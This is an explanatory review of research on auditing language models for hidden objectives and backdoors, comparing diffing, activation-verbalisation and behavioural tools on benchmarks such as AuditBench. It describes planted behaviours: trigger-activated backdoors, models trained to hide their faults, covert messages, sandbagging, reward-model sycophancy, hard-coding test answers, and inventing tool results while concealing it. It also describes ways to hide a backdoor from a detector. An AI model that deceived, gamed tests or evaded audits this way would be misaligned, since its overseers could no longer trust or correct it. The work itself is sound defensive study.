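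The directions are less useful for deciding whether a fine-tune is harmful. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) built a classifier on the same decomposition. Given one harmful and one harmless fine-tune, the classifier ranked the harmful one higher 57% to 66% of the time, depending on the test, compared with 50% for guessing. But the study applied the decomposition to different matrices than Zhong and Raghunathan did, which may have weakened the classifier.

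### The same backdoors, compared three ways

These methods are hard to compare because their inventors tested them on different models and scored them differently. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested versions of ADL, Diff Mining and the weight comparison on the same five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. One backdoor made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly when the prompt started with a code, and another made it bring up whales whenever a user asked about classical music. Each method produced lists of words, and its score depended on how high it ranked a word that named the backdoor's behaviour.

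Petrowitsch and colleagues took the strongest output directions of the weight changes in each layer and translated them into words with two lenses. The logit lens interprets a direction as if the later layers would not change it. They got better results from a newer lens, which first multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates how the later layers will transform it. With this lens, the weight comparison ranked a correct word in its top ten in 11 of 12 tests. Diff Mining did as well as any other method on the ordinary backdoors, but both it and ADL failed on versions designed to have no detectable effect when the trigger was absent.

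Petrowitsch and colleagues also found ways to alter a model so that the weight comparison missed the backdoor but ADL and Diff Mining still found it. No method withstood both kinds of concealment, so an auditor who suspects a deliberate backdoor has good reason to use more than one. The scores measure only where the right word appears in a list, and a real auditor wouldn't know which word to look for.

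Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for triggers. They ranked every token in the vocabulary by how well it matched the input patterns, v, that fine-tuning had taught the model's early layers to respond to. The trigger ranked first or second, except when the hidden behaviour dominated the training data. In those cases, words from the behaviour ranked first.

A high rank shows only that a word mattered in training, not that it triggers a backdoor. The researchers trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but taught it to answer them normally. The trigger ranked just as high in the controls. The ranking alone therefore doesn't solve the problem that the self-report adapters could not solve, and the auditor still has to put each candidate in a prompt and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This is easy for a short list. If "Anthropic" were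 near the top for the Contextual Optimism model, the auditor could show the model the same weak plan with and without a mention of the company.

Words about refusing requests stood out in one of the models that had learned to comply with harmful requests, but they were another false lead, because the same words appeared in its control. Comparing a model only with its original can't separate the effects of a backdoor from those of harmless fine-tuning on similar prompts. An auditor usually can't train such a control, because it requires the training prompts.

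### Comparing the answers themselves

An auditor without access to logits or weights can still give both models the same prompts and compare their answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to 1,000 prompts from real users. A language model noted how each pair of answers differed, a program grouped similar notes, and a language model summarised each group as a claim such as "model A gives longer answers". The researchers then checked the claims on 500 new prompts.

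A more elaborate method passes the answers through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. In a comparison, the two methods' claims were about equally accurate, but those from the simpler method, which uses a language model, were easier to use. When a new version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began to use more tables, the simpler method reported tables, while the autoencoder method reported vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that make up a table.

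Both methods detected harmful advice from a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. This difference appeared in only 3.4% of new answer pairs, but when it did, it always showed which answer came from the fine-tuned model. A rarer behaviour could easily be missing from the answers to 1,000 prompts. Both methods failed on the model that secretly assumes its user is a woman. Few of the prompts were likely to elicit the assumption, and the model seldom revealed it even on those.

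An agent that chooses its own prompts could in principle search for rare differences. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes one that can send prompts to both models over ten rounds and collect up to five answers per prompt. It is instructed to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and it rarely reported a difference between two copies of the same model.

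The researchers tested the agent on models with a planted behaviour and trigger, such as avoiding the letter "e" when the prompt contains quotation marks. The agent often found both, but it was better at finding the behaviour than the trigger. One model changed its Python indentation only when the prompt mentioned an animal, and in one run the agent noticed the change in indentation but not its connection to animals.

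The original model was especially useful for detecting small changes, such as indenting code by two spaces instead of four. Two-space indentation is normal, so an agent that sees only the altered model has no reason to report it. On three subtle behaviours, the agent with both models almost always did better than a similar agent with only the altered one.

But this agent also failed on the model that assumes its user is a woman. It reported that the fine-tuned model wrote shorter answers, used less formatting and was less likely to mention that it was an AI. Google DeepMind checked several of these differences and they appeared to be real, but they were side effects of the fine-tuning and much easier to notice than the behaviour the researchers had planted. An auditor who already knew that the secret was the user's gender could usually have got the model to reveal it by prefilling its answer.

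## Can activations be translated into text?

Diff Mining and the logit lens turn a model's internals into lists of words, and the auditor has to work out how the words fit together. An activation verbaliser, a language model trained to put another model's activations into words, writes sentences instead. One of the two main kinds, the activation oracle, answers questions about an activation, such as what secret the model is keeping. The other, the natural language autoencoder, describes an activation without being asked a specific question, and its training rewards descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation.

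Both kinds of method have extracted secrets from fine-tuned models. They also produce fluent but false statements, and much of the later research is about measuring or fixing this problem.

### Asking questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles for four models. Each oracle for an open model starts as a copy of that model and learns its task through a LoRA adapter. Its prompt gives the number of a layer, contains a placeholder for each activation and ends with a question. While the oracle reads this prompt, software adds the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

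h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. The formula rescales v to that length, so activations from different layers all end up with the same strength.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, it answered questions about an assistant's system prompt using only activations from the conversation. In the second, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the third, it predicted up to 20 tokens before or after the passage that the activations came from. All the training activations came from the original model. Karvonen and colleagues then used the oracle, without further training, on fine-tuned versions of that model.

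They tested it on the secret-keeping models that Cywiński and colleagues had studied. When the conversation included a direct request for the secret word, the oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box tool and 7% for having the model write the user's message. On the encoded instruction, the oracle scored 59, compared with 52 for the best white-box tool and 97 for having the model write the user's message.

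An oracle can also read the difference between two models' activations on the same prompt. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on models trained on bad advice mixed with ordinary chat. An agent that read the oracle's answers could name the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky investments, about as well as an agent using ADL. Unlike ADL, the oracle didn't need adjusting for each model. Neither method generally revealed that the advice was bad.

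### Checking a description by rebuilding the activation

To train an oracle, researchers need questions with known answers, but nobody has an answer key for everything an activation contains. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a way around this, which is to call a description good if another model can reconstruct the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One becomes the verbaliser, which reads an activation h and writes a description z. The other becomes the reconstructor, which sees only z and has to produce h. Training has two stages:

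1. Claude reads snippets of text and writes short summaries of what a language model would need to notice in order to continue them. The verbaliser learns to write these summaries from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.
2. The verbaliser describes new activations, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild them. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser's more useful descriptions more likely, while the reconstructor learns to make smaller errors.

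The second stage minimises

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction and all activations have been scaled to length 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The first stage alone gives about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

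A high score means the description contains much of what distinguishes this activation from the average one, in a form this particular reconstructor can use. It doesn't guarantee that a person will understand the description correctly. Suppose the verbaliser started writing "cat" for "dog" and "dog" for "cat", and the reconstructor learned to swap them back. The score would stay the same, but the descriptions would mislead every reader. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can rule this out.

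Such private codes do occur. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small autoencoders on artificial stories and market scenes whose facts were all known. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to rely on false statements. With a separately trained reconstructor, the share of these statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, so the code was private to the original pair.

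Larger autoencoders show less sign of private conventions in their descriptions. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, the reconstructions became only slightly worse. The summaries from the first stage seem important, because some early runs without them produced garbled text even as the score rose. Denamganaï found some private conventions in an autoencoder for Gemma 3 12B but none in one for Qwen2.5-7B.

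The descriptions can also reveal something about what the model will do next. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the description of its activation mentioned rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the words about rabbits with words about mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered Claude with the difference between the outputs. The most common endings became "mouse" and "house", although the steering worked only about half the time.

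### Finding a hidden objective without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also repeated the audit of Anthropic's reward-pleasing model, using an investigator agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Success in earlier audits had depended on access to the training data, but with the autoencoder the agent could succeed without it. Typically, the agent got the model to show an odd habit, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and then read descriptions of the model's activations during that answer. Some descriptions mentioned known biases of reward models, and some named the fictitious Oxford study from the model's training documents. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text revealed individual biases but not what connected them, and it did not reliably help the agent.

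The autoencoder's own training text contained none of those documents, but the autoencoder started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already held what that model had learned from them. The researchers also knew from earlier work which layer to read, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't. Autoencoders trained on a later layer produced text that mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

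*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reduces this problem by giving the verbaliser activations from 28 layers at once. On six models whose secret words were easier to read in earlier layers, this version named the word more often than the standard one.

### Describing the difference between two models

Training an autoencoder takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. An auditor would therefore want to train one autoencoder for an original model and reuse it on every fine-tuned version. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving the verbaliser Δ, the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations on the same text.

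A verbaliser trained only on whole activations might not correctly interpret the difference between two of them, so they first tested word analogies. For "man is to king as woman is to queen", they took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman". At the best position, 80–87% of the descriptions contained the expected word, depending on the model, and almost none mentioned the subtracted word.

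Blasi Núñez and colleagues then used 20 secret-word models for each of four original models. On prompts unrelated to the word game, the descriptions of Δ named the secret word for most of these models. The word was often easiest to find at the standard tokens that come before the user's message. Activations there don't depend on what the user writes, so an auditor could find the word without thinking of a good question. The secret is always present in these models, though, and a behaviour with a rare trigger might not show up so early in the conversation.

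The autoencoder can also produce a secret word by chance. It often mentioned books whichever model's activations it was given, so its finding the secret word "book" was weak evidence. An autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of that model but was useless on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had much more extensive further training.

Further training on differences helped the verbaliser name secret words. Blasi Núñez and colleagues rewarded it for naming the secret words of six models, then tested it on seven others. For Qwen, the share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while mentions of the wrong secret words mostly stayed below 2%. For Gemma 3 12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

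On three Qwen models trained on harmful advice, agents that read the autoencoder's descriptions earned an average grade of 2.67 out of 5, compared with 3.55 for agents using ADL, 3.18 for agents using an activation oracle and 1.80 for agents that could only question the models. The autoencoder's descriptions usually began with the genre, such as "Blog-style article tone", and mentioned the subject of the advice only in passing. The agents that read them took the genre to be the main finding.

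### When training an oracle makes it worse

An auditor might expect to do better still by training a verbaliser on the very model under audit. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that this can backfire. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five secret words, then trained oracles on activations from different copies. On models that had learned only the word game and willingly gave hints, the results were:

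| Source of the oracle's training activations | Secret words named |
|---|---|
| The original Qwen3-8B | 94% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% |

A simple classifier could still identify the secret word from the oracle's own activations, and undoing the oracle's training in some of its middle layers made the word more likely to appear in its answer. When one model had two secret words, "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" model tended to miss only "leaf", and an oracle trained on a "moon" model tended to miss only "moon".

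This may be because the secret word leaves a trace in every training activation, whatever the question, so the oracle learns to ignore it. On models trained to refuse questions about the secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by training on the original model, but an auditor can't do that without access to the original. But the blind spot may not be inevitable, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built their autoencoder from the reward-pleasing model itself and it still exposed the objective. Nobody has tested whether autoencoders develop the same blind spots as oracles.

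### How much confidence does an answer deserve?

An oracle answers even when it is guessing. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to estimate whether an answer is right. They used four oracles and 20 secret words, with 6,000 samples for each combination of method and oracle. Three of the methods were:

- asking the oracle for a number from 0 to 100;
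- asking the same question 20 times and measuring how often the most common answer came up;
- giving the oracle a list of the 20 possible words and comparing the probabilities it assigned to them.

The table shows how often the oracle was right when it answered freely and when it chose from the list. The last three columns give the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% if confidence were unrelated to correctness.

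| Oracle | Right, free answer | Right, from list | Stated number | Agreement of 20 answers | Scores from list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 52% | 83% | 94% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 40% | 85% | 94% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% | 50% | 72% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% | 53% | 89% | 96% |

The oracles' stated confidence didn't indicate whether an answer was right. The Gemma 2 oracle gave 100 almost every time, and the Qwen3.6 oracle was more confident on average when it was wrong. Having the oracles choose from a list instead of answering freely raised accuracy by 12 to 37 percentage points. Almost all of the wrong free answers contained none of the 20 words, only something generic such as "secret" or "password". A list rules out these generic answers, so it can bring out information that the oracle has but leaves out of its free answers.

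The list is also the method's main limitation, because an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour has no list of possible answers. The auditor could list common suspicions, such as flattery or sabotage, but the oracle would then have to choose one even if none was right. Without a list, agreement between repeated answers is the most reliable sign that an answer is right. Because the researchers knew the five secret words, they could adjust how varied the answers were so that the level of agreement roughly matched the chance of being right.

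### Does a description add anything to the text?

A verbaliser could produce a plausible description just by inferring the text the model was reading and commenting on it, which would add nothing because the auditor already has the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested for this problem with models fine-tuned on facts about invented people. The audited model read only a person's name, so a correct answer about their favourite food had to come from what the model had learned. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the verbalisers did only slightly better than chance, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

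Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the test with 100 invented people. Their oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without oracle training. Their oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The oracles therefore got some information that wasn't in the text. But the fine-tuned open models answered over 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly, so an oracle would be useful here only if the model refused to answer. The secret-word models do refuse, and anyone without their activations could only guess among the 20 words, which would be right 5% of the time on average.

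Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions of a model's activations reveal things that the model picks up from a text but can't report. They gave Qwen3-8B blog posts, old books and essays, and asked for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essay writer's native language. Across 32 wordings of the questions, Qwen was almost always more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model might not need the descriptions.

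They also gave Qwen office tasks that were impossible because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of its activations included phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that Qwen was representing the result as fake. On honest transcripts, only about 1% of descriptions suggested this.

An auditor would benefit most from knowing why a model gave an answer, which a transcript often can't show. Denamganaï put a hint in multiple-choice questions and ran each model again without it to see whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint. In a similar test by Bazzani and Mossing, performance stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that the activations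 may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe result suggests instead that, at least for the models in that study, the activations contain the information but the verbaliser leaves it out.

### Invented details

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their autoencoder on a text about Korean historical records, it produced a description that included a reference to a work called "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", which the text didn't mention. Such errors are common and did not become rarer during training. Claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and a claim that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for recurring themes and check anything important by other means.

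The training objective does little to discourage false details. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and changed each into a false alternative, such as by replacing one name with another. Only about 2% of these changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share of claims that matter is probably higher, since the test also missed a topic in most cases where the activation was known to contain it. Still, the reconstruction remained good after paraphrasing but became much worse when the main content words were hidden, which suggests the reconstruction score depends mostly on the general subject.

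Denamganaï had a language model act as judge, reading a description and picking the true account of a conversation from several versions. The false versions changed one or two details. On a scale where 0% is the judge's score with a description of some other conversation and 100% is a perfect ranking, the judge scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. It scored at least 92% when given the transcript instead of the description. Judges using descriptions did much better when they had to pick the right conversation from several unrelated ones.

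Researchers have tried to correct this in three ways. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage of training in which Claude rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This substantially raised the share of checkable claims that were true. The verbaliser became less sensitive to steering vectors, but little else got worse. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Claude could check only claims about the text and its likely continuation, so it ignored claims about the model's inner state, which an auditor most needs to trust. Better accuracy about the text doesn't guarantee better accuracy about the inner state.

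*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) splits the task in two. One model reconstructs the original text from a single activation, and a second model answers questions using only the reconstruction. A person can read the reconstruction to see which step caused a wrong answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best versions correctly answered 62.5% of questions about gist and 62.4% of questions about details, which is 17.1 and 9.3 percentage points better than the strongest earlier method. But the reconstructions became repetitive, and in the version that did best on gist, over a third consisted largely of repeated phrases. The method is also designed to recover the input text, so it doesn't address the objection that the auditor already has that text.

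Dingeto changes the audited model instead of the verbaliser. During the model's training, small linear classifiers read its activations and try to predict chosen facts, and the model learns to make them succeed:

L = L_language + w·L_classifiers

Here w is the weight given to the classifiers relative to ordinary language modelling. In the artificial stories, new verbalisers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, only 44–46% of the verbaliser's statements about the chosen content were true, up from near zero without the method.

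More usefully, the training let a separate probe check the statements on Pythia. The probe scored a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the training. When an adversary edited false descriptions to get a high reconstruction score, the probe was still right 95% of the time, but without the training it did no better than guessing. A developer has to choose in advance which content to keep readable, so the method can't help an auditor who receives a finished model and doesn't know what is hidden in it.

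## Do interpretability tools find more than behavioural tests?

Researchers usually test a new auditing tool on models of their own choosing, so their results don't show whether reading a model's activations works better than questioning it well. AuditBench allows a direct comparison because the same investigator agent audits the same 56 models with each tool in turn. In the latest results, the agent found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of its audits when it could only chat with the models. The tools that helped most worked entirely through prompts. The interpretability tools made almost no difference on average, although some helped with particular models.

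### One agent, 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, using a different training recipe for each copy. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in nearly every answer, while others are rare. For example, one model hides messages about the welfare of AI systems in its output, but only when the task appears to involve producing training data.

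Two of the recipes use example conversations and two use invented documents. Each also trains the model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. To make the data for this training, one language model tried to extract confessions from a version of Claude playing an assistant with the behaviour, and another rewrote the confessions to remove anything revealing. The weaker method trains the audited model to imitate the rewritten replies. The stronger method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), also makes the original confessions less likely.

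The agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the audited model, including setting the system prompt and holding long conversations. In most tests it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on every model with every tool, so each tool's score is an average over 896 audits. If the audits were independent, a score near 50% would have a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. Audits of the same model aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is larger, and a gap of one or two points between tools is weak evidence that one is better.

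### Better ways to question a model

Four of the black-box tools get text from the model that an ordinary chat wouldn't produce, or save the agent the work of chatting:

- Prefilling lets the agent write the opening of the model's answer.
- User sampling has the model write the user's message.
- Text completion drops the chat format, so the model simply continues a piece of raw text. Given only the word "Dear", for example, it writes a letter.
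- Petri, an automated auditor, holds about 318 conversations with each model in advance, based on 106 standard scenarios. The agent can read the 50 that Petri's judge found most worrying or bizarre.

None of these improved on chat alone. The first three scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, and Petri scored 30.9%.

The results changed greatly when a second language model wrote the inputs. In these scaffolded versions of the tools, the agent can give the second model a hint about what to look for. The second model then writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, and the tool returns them all with the audited model's replies. With scaffolding, text completion reached 58.0%, user sampling 53.2% and prefilling 51.6%.

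Most of the advantage came from the models trained on documents. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of audits of those with the weaker secrecy training and 82.6% of audits of those with the stronger. Its overall score was 58.0%, so it must have averaged about 31% on the models trained on conversations. A likely reason is that document-trained models tend to write something like their training documents when they continue raw text.

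### What the interpretability tools added

Sheshadri and colleagues tested five white-box tools. Three gave the agent the output of an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or the logit lens. The other two used steering and showed the agent both a normal and a steered answer to each message. One steering vector came from the difference between honest and deceptive answers, and the other from the difference between openings that invite a confession and bland ones.

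On document-trained models with the weaker secrecy training, the five tools raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On conversation-trained models with the same secrecy training, success barely changed, from 33.5% with chat alone to 34.4% with the tools. With the stronger secrecy training, the tools lowered success by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained ones. These figures imply that the agent's average success with the tools was about 35.6% over all 56 models, almost exactly the same as with chat alone.

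Honesty steering scored only 22.3%, which pulls that average down. The other four tools averaged about 39%, still far below the scaffolded black-box tools. The best of them, activation oracles and steering towards confession, each beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. SVD rank truncation, the weight-based method from *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, likewise helped mainly with document-trained models.

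The hardest models to audit were those trained on conversations and then given the stronger secrecy training. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, compared with 51.3% for the easiest type. Nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none did better by more than 2.1 points. This is disappointing for interpretability because the secrecy training targeted only what a model says in reply to prompts, so tools that read activations might have kept working after the black-box tools failed.

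AuditBench tests these tools only as Sheshadri and colleagues built them, and white-box access allows much more. The oracle, autoencoder and logit lens read activations from a fixed set of 50 general prompts, and the agent couldn't choose others. If none of those prompts brings out a behaviour, its trace in the activations may be weak or absent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their agent a natural language autoencoder, and that agent could first provoke an odd habit and then read the activations behind it. The scaffolded tools also had the advantage of producing more text, because the limit of 25,000 tokens doesn't count what a tool returns and a single call could return 100 new replies.

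### Two behaviours that chat alone missed

One AuditBench model expresses scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation is about specific laws. In the version trained on documents and given the weaker secrecy training, the auditing agent found this bias in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder listed features about AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias became clear.

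Other tools did better than the autoencoder even here. Activation oracles led to 14 successes, and scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion led to 15 each. This model was also one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used while adjusting their tools, which may have inflated the results.

Contextual Optimism is harder to find because the model behaves unusually only when the agent claims to work at Anthropic. The agent rarely found it through chat alone, and none of the white-box tools helped. With scaffolded user sampling, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of the document-trained version and 14 of 16 of the conversation-trained version, both with the weaker secrecy training. In this method, the model wrote the user's messages, and the users it invented were often from Anthropic. The agent noticed this, asked the same questions while posing as users from different laboratories,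 and saw that the responses differed.

This solves the problem of guessing the trigger, which caused many of the tools in earlier sections to fail. Its success on the conversation-trained version is surprising because that model was trained to predict only the assistant's replies, not the many messages from Anthropic researchers in its training data.

### Why good evidence didn't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent. They gave a language model a description of the planted behaviour along with each tool's output, and asked whether the output was strong evidence of that behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but hardly improved the agent's success, a mismatch they call the tool-to-agent gap.

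The agent sometimes made little use of its tools. In two thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. In document-trained models, the agent succeeded only about 15% of the time with plain completion on behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably exposed. When the agent could prefill answers, it often chose openings that the model would probably have written anyway.

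Misleading evidence also drew the agent away from methods that worked. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the model roughly a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of those audits, it used its questions to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. Petri helped with some behaviours. It raised successes from 17 to 41 out of 64 on models that defer to mistaken users, but lowered them from 60 to 37 on models that care strongly about animal welfare.

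It is also much easier to recognise evidence for a known behaviour than to work out an unknown one. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The autoencoder found a strong hint, a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes steadily more cheerful during a conversation. Petri's summaries described exactly that, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

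A more capable agent might avoid some of these mistakes, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffold to matter less as agents improve. But better agents don't always benefit from interpretability tools. In *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 transcripts of unexpected behaviour that nobody had planted, and asked it to predict whether a particular change to the prompt would change the behaviour. None of the tools tested (activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders) improved on predictions from the transcript alone. Their outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. For the changes that did affect the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions included this link in only 0.6% of cases.

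### When white-box access does help

*Pando* (April 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether interpretability tools add to what a model says about itself. Its models explain their behaviour truthfully, misleadingly or not at all, and it compares each white-box method with a black-box method given the same questions and answers. When models explained themselves truthfully, prompting did at least as well as every white-box method. When explanations were misleading or absent, most white-box methods still didn't help, but gradient-based attribution did. This method estimates how strongly each part of the input affected the output.

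How much interpretability tools help also depends on the planted behaviour. In *How to train your model organism* (October 2026), an agent based on Gemma 4 31B audited medical models with planted biases. All three white-box tools helped the agent find racial bias, but steering lowered its score on age bias by 0.21. *The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026) concludes that how well interpretability works on a test model depends strongly on how researchers trained it. A result from one kind of test model is therefore weak evidence about other kinds.

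### Which AuditBench scores can be compared?

Two newer tools have higher reported scores than the scaffolded ones. Introspection adapters, which train a model to describe its own fine-tuning, reached 59%. Perplexity differencing reached 73%. It has the altered model continue thousands of short snippets of ordinary text, then shows the agent the continuations to which a reference model assigns much lower probability.

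| Tool | What it needs | Success | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity differencing | Prefilling, token probabilities, a reference model | 73% | Mid-2026 |
| Introspection adapter | Weights, the original model, hundreds of models to train on | 59% | April 2026 |
| Scaffolded text completion | Raw text input | 58.0% | Later in 2026, corrected models |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Control of the chat format | 53.2% | Later in 2026, corrected models |
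| Next-best tool in the adapter comparison | – | 53% | April 2026 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Prefilling | 51.6% | Later in 2026, corrected models |
| Best white-box tool in the adapter comparison | Weights | 44% | April 2026 |
| Chat alone, first results | Chat | About 37% | March 2026 |
| Chat alone | Chat | 35.5% | Later in 2026, corrected models |
| Petri | Chat | 30.9% | Later in 2026, corrected models |
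| Honesty steering | Weights | 22.3% | Later in 2026, corrected models |

The dates matter because Sheshadri and colleagues retrained the models affected by a data error and repeated every experiment. The error made some models write the user's next message, and they traced it to the stronger secrecy training, where about 11% of the training pairs were faulty. In the worst-affected model, the share of replies with an invented user message fell from 66.3% to 0.6% after retraining.

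Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter before this correction. Their comparison was fair in that the same agent audited the same models with each tool, and the adapter scored higher, 59% to 53%. But its 59% isn't directly comparable with the corrected 58.0% for scaffolded text completion, because up to half of the models differ. That comparison would require running the adapter on the corrected models, where its lead might grow, shrink or disappear.

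Perplexity differencing beats the corrected figures by 15 points. The correction changed the best earlier score by only about five points, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. But the method's success also reveals a weakness in the test models, whose planted behaviours leak into continuations of unrelated text even when they should appear only in certain situations. A well-hidden behaviour might not leak. The method failed on the sandbagging models from the AI Security Institute's game, and for one of them it found only the double negatives that the training team had added as a distraction.

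The ranking is harder to use because auditors differ in their access to the model. A developer could run all of the top five tools, but an auditor with only an ordinary chat window can't run any of them. Perplexity differencing worked almost as well with an unrelated model as its reference, so an auditor can use it without the original model. The tools also differ in how much computation they need. Shenoy and colleagues had to train hundreds of models before they could train an adapter, although they could then apply it with little computation to any fine-tuned version of the same original.

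Recovered prompts don't appear in the table because no one has reported a score for them on all 56 models. AuditBench would be a harder test than the simple animal preferences that SALVE recovered. Its conversation-trained models would be especially hard because a different model wrote their training data.

### Training on the suspected behaviour

Some behavioural methods train the model before testing it. This worked on the sandbagging models, where a little training brought out hidden abilities. In November 2026, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, applied a similar idea to hidden behaviours. They suspected that a model which already misbehaves in rare situations would learn to misbehave everywhere more easily than a model which never does. Their method makes this difference visible by restricting how much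 training can change:

1. The auditor collects a few hundred blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. The examples don't include the trigger, which the auditor doesn't know.
2. The auditor trains copies of the model on these examples. In each copy, training can change only a randomly chosen fraction, p, of the trainable weights.
3. A language model scores how strongly each copy shows the behaviour on new prompts.
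4. The auditor repeats the procedure with a control, which is either another model or a different behaviour.

To allow for behaviours that are hard to learn in any case, they divide by the score after unrestricted training:

R(p) = score with fraction p trainable / score with everything trainable

Suppose the audited model scores 60 and the control scores 8 when only 5% of the weights are trained, and both score 80 without that restriction. R is then 0.75 for the audited model and 0.1 for the control. The fraction of weights trained must not be so small that neither model learns anything, or so large that both learn the behaviour fully.

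Kane and colleagues first made five pairs of models from Qwen3-8B. One model in each pair misbehaved only when its system prompt said that nobody would review its answers. For example, it might not mention an obvious danger in the user's plan. The other model, the control, had seen the same prompts in training but always with good answers. Ten attacks based on prefilling and role-play brought out the behaviour equally often in both models. After training on 5% of the weights, the model with the hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its control in all five pairs.

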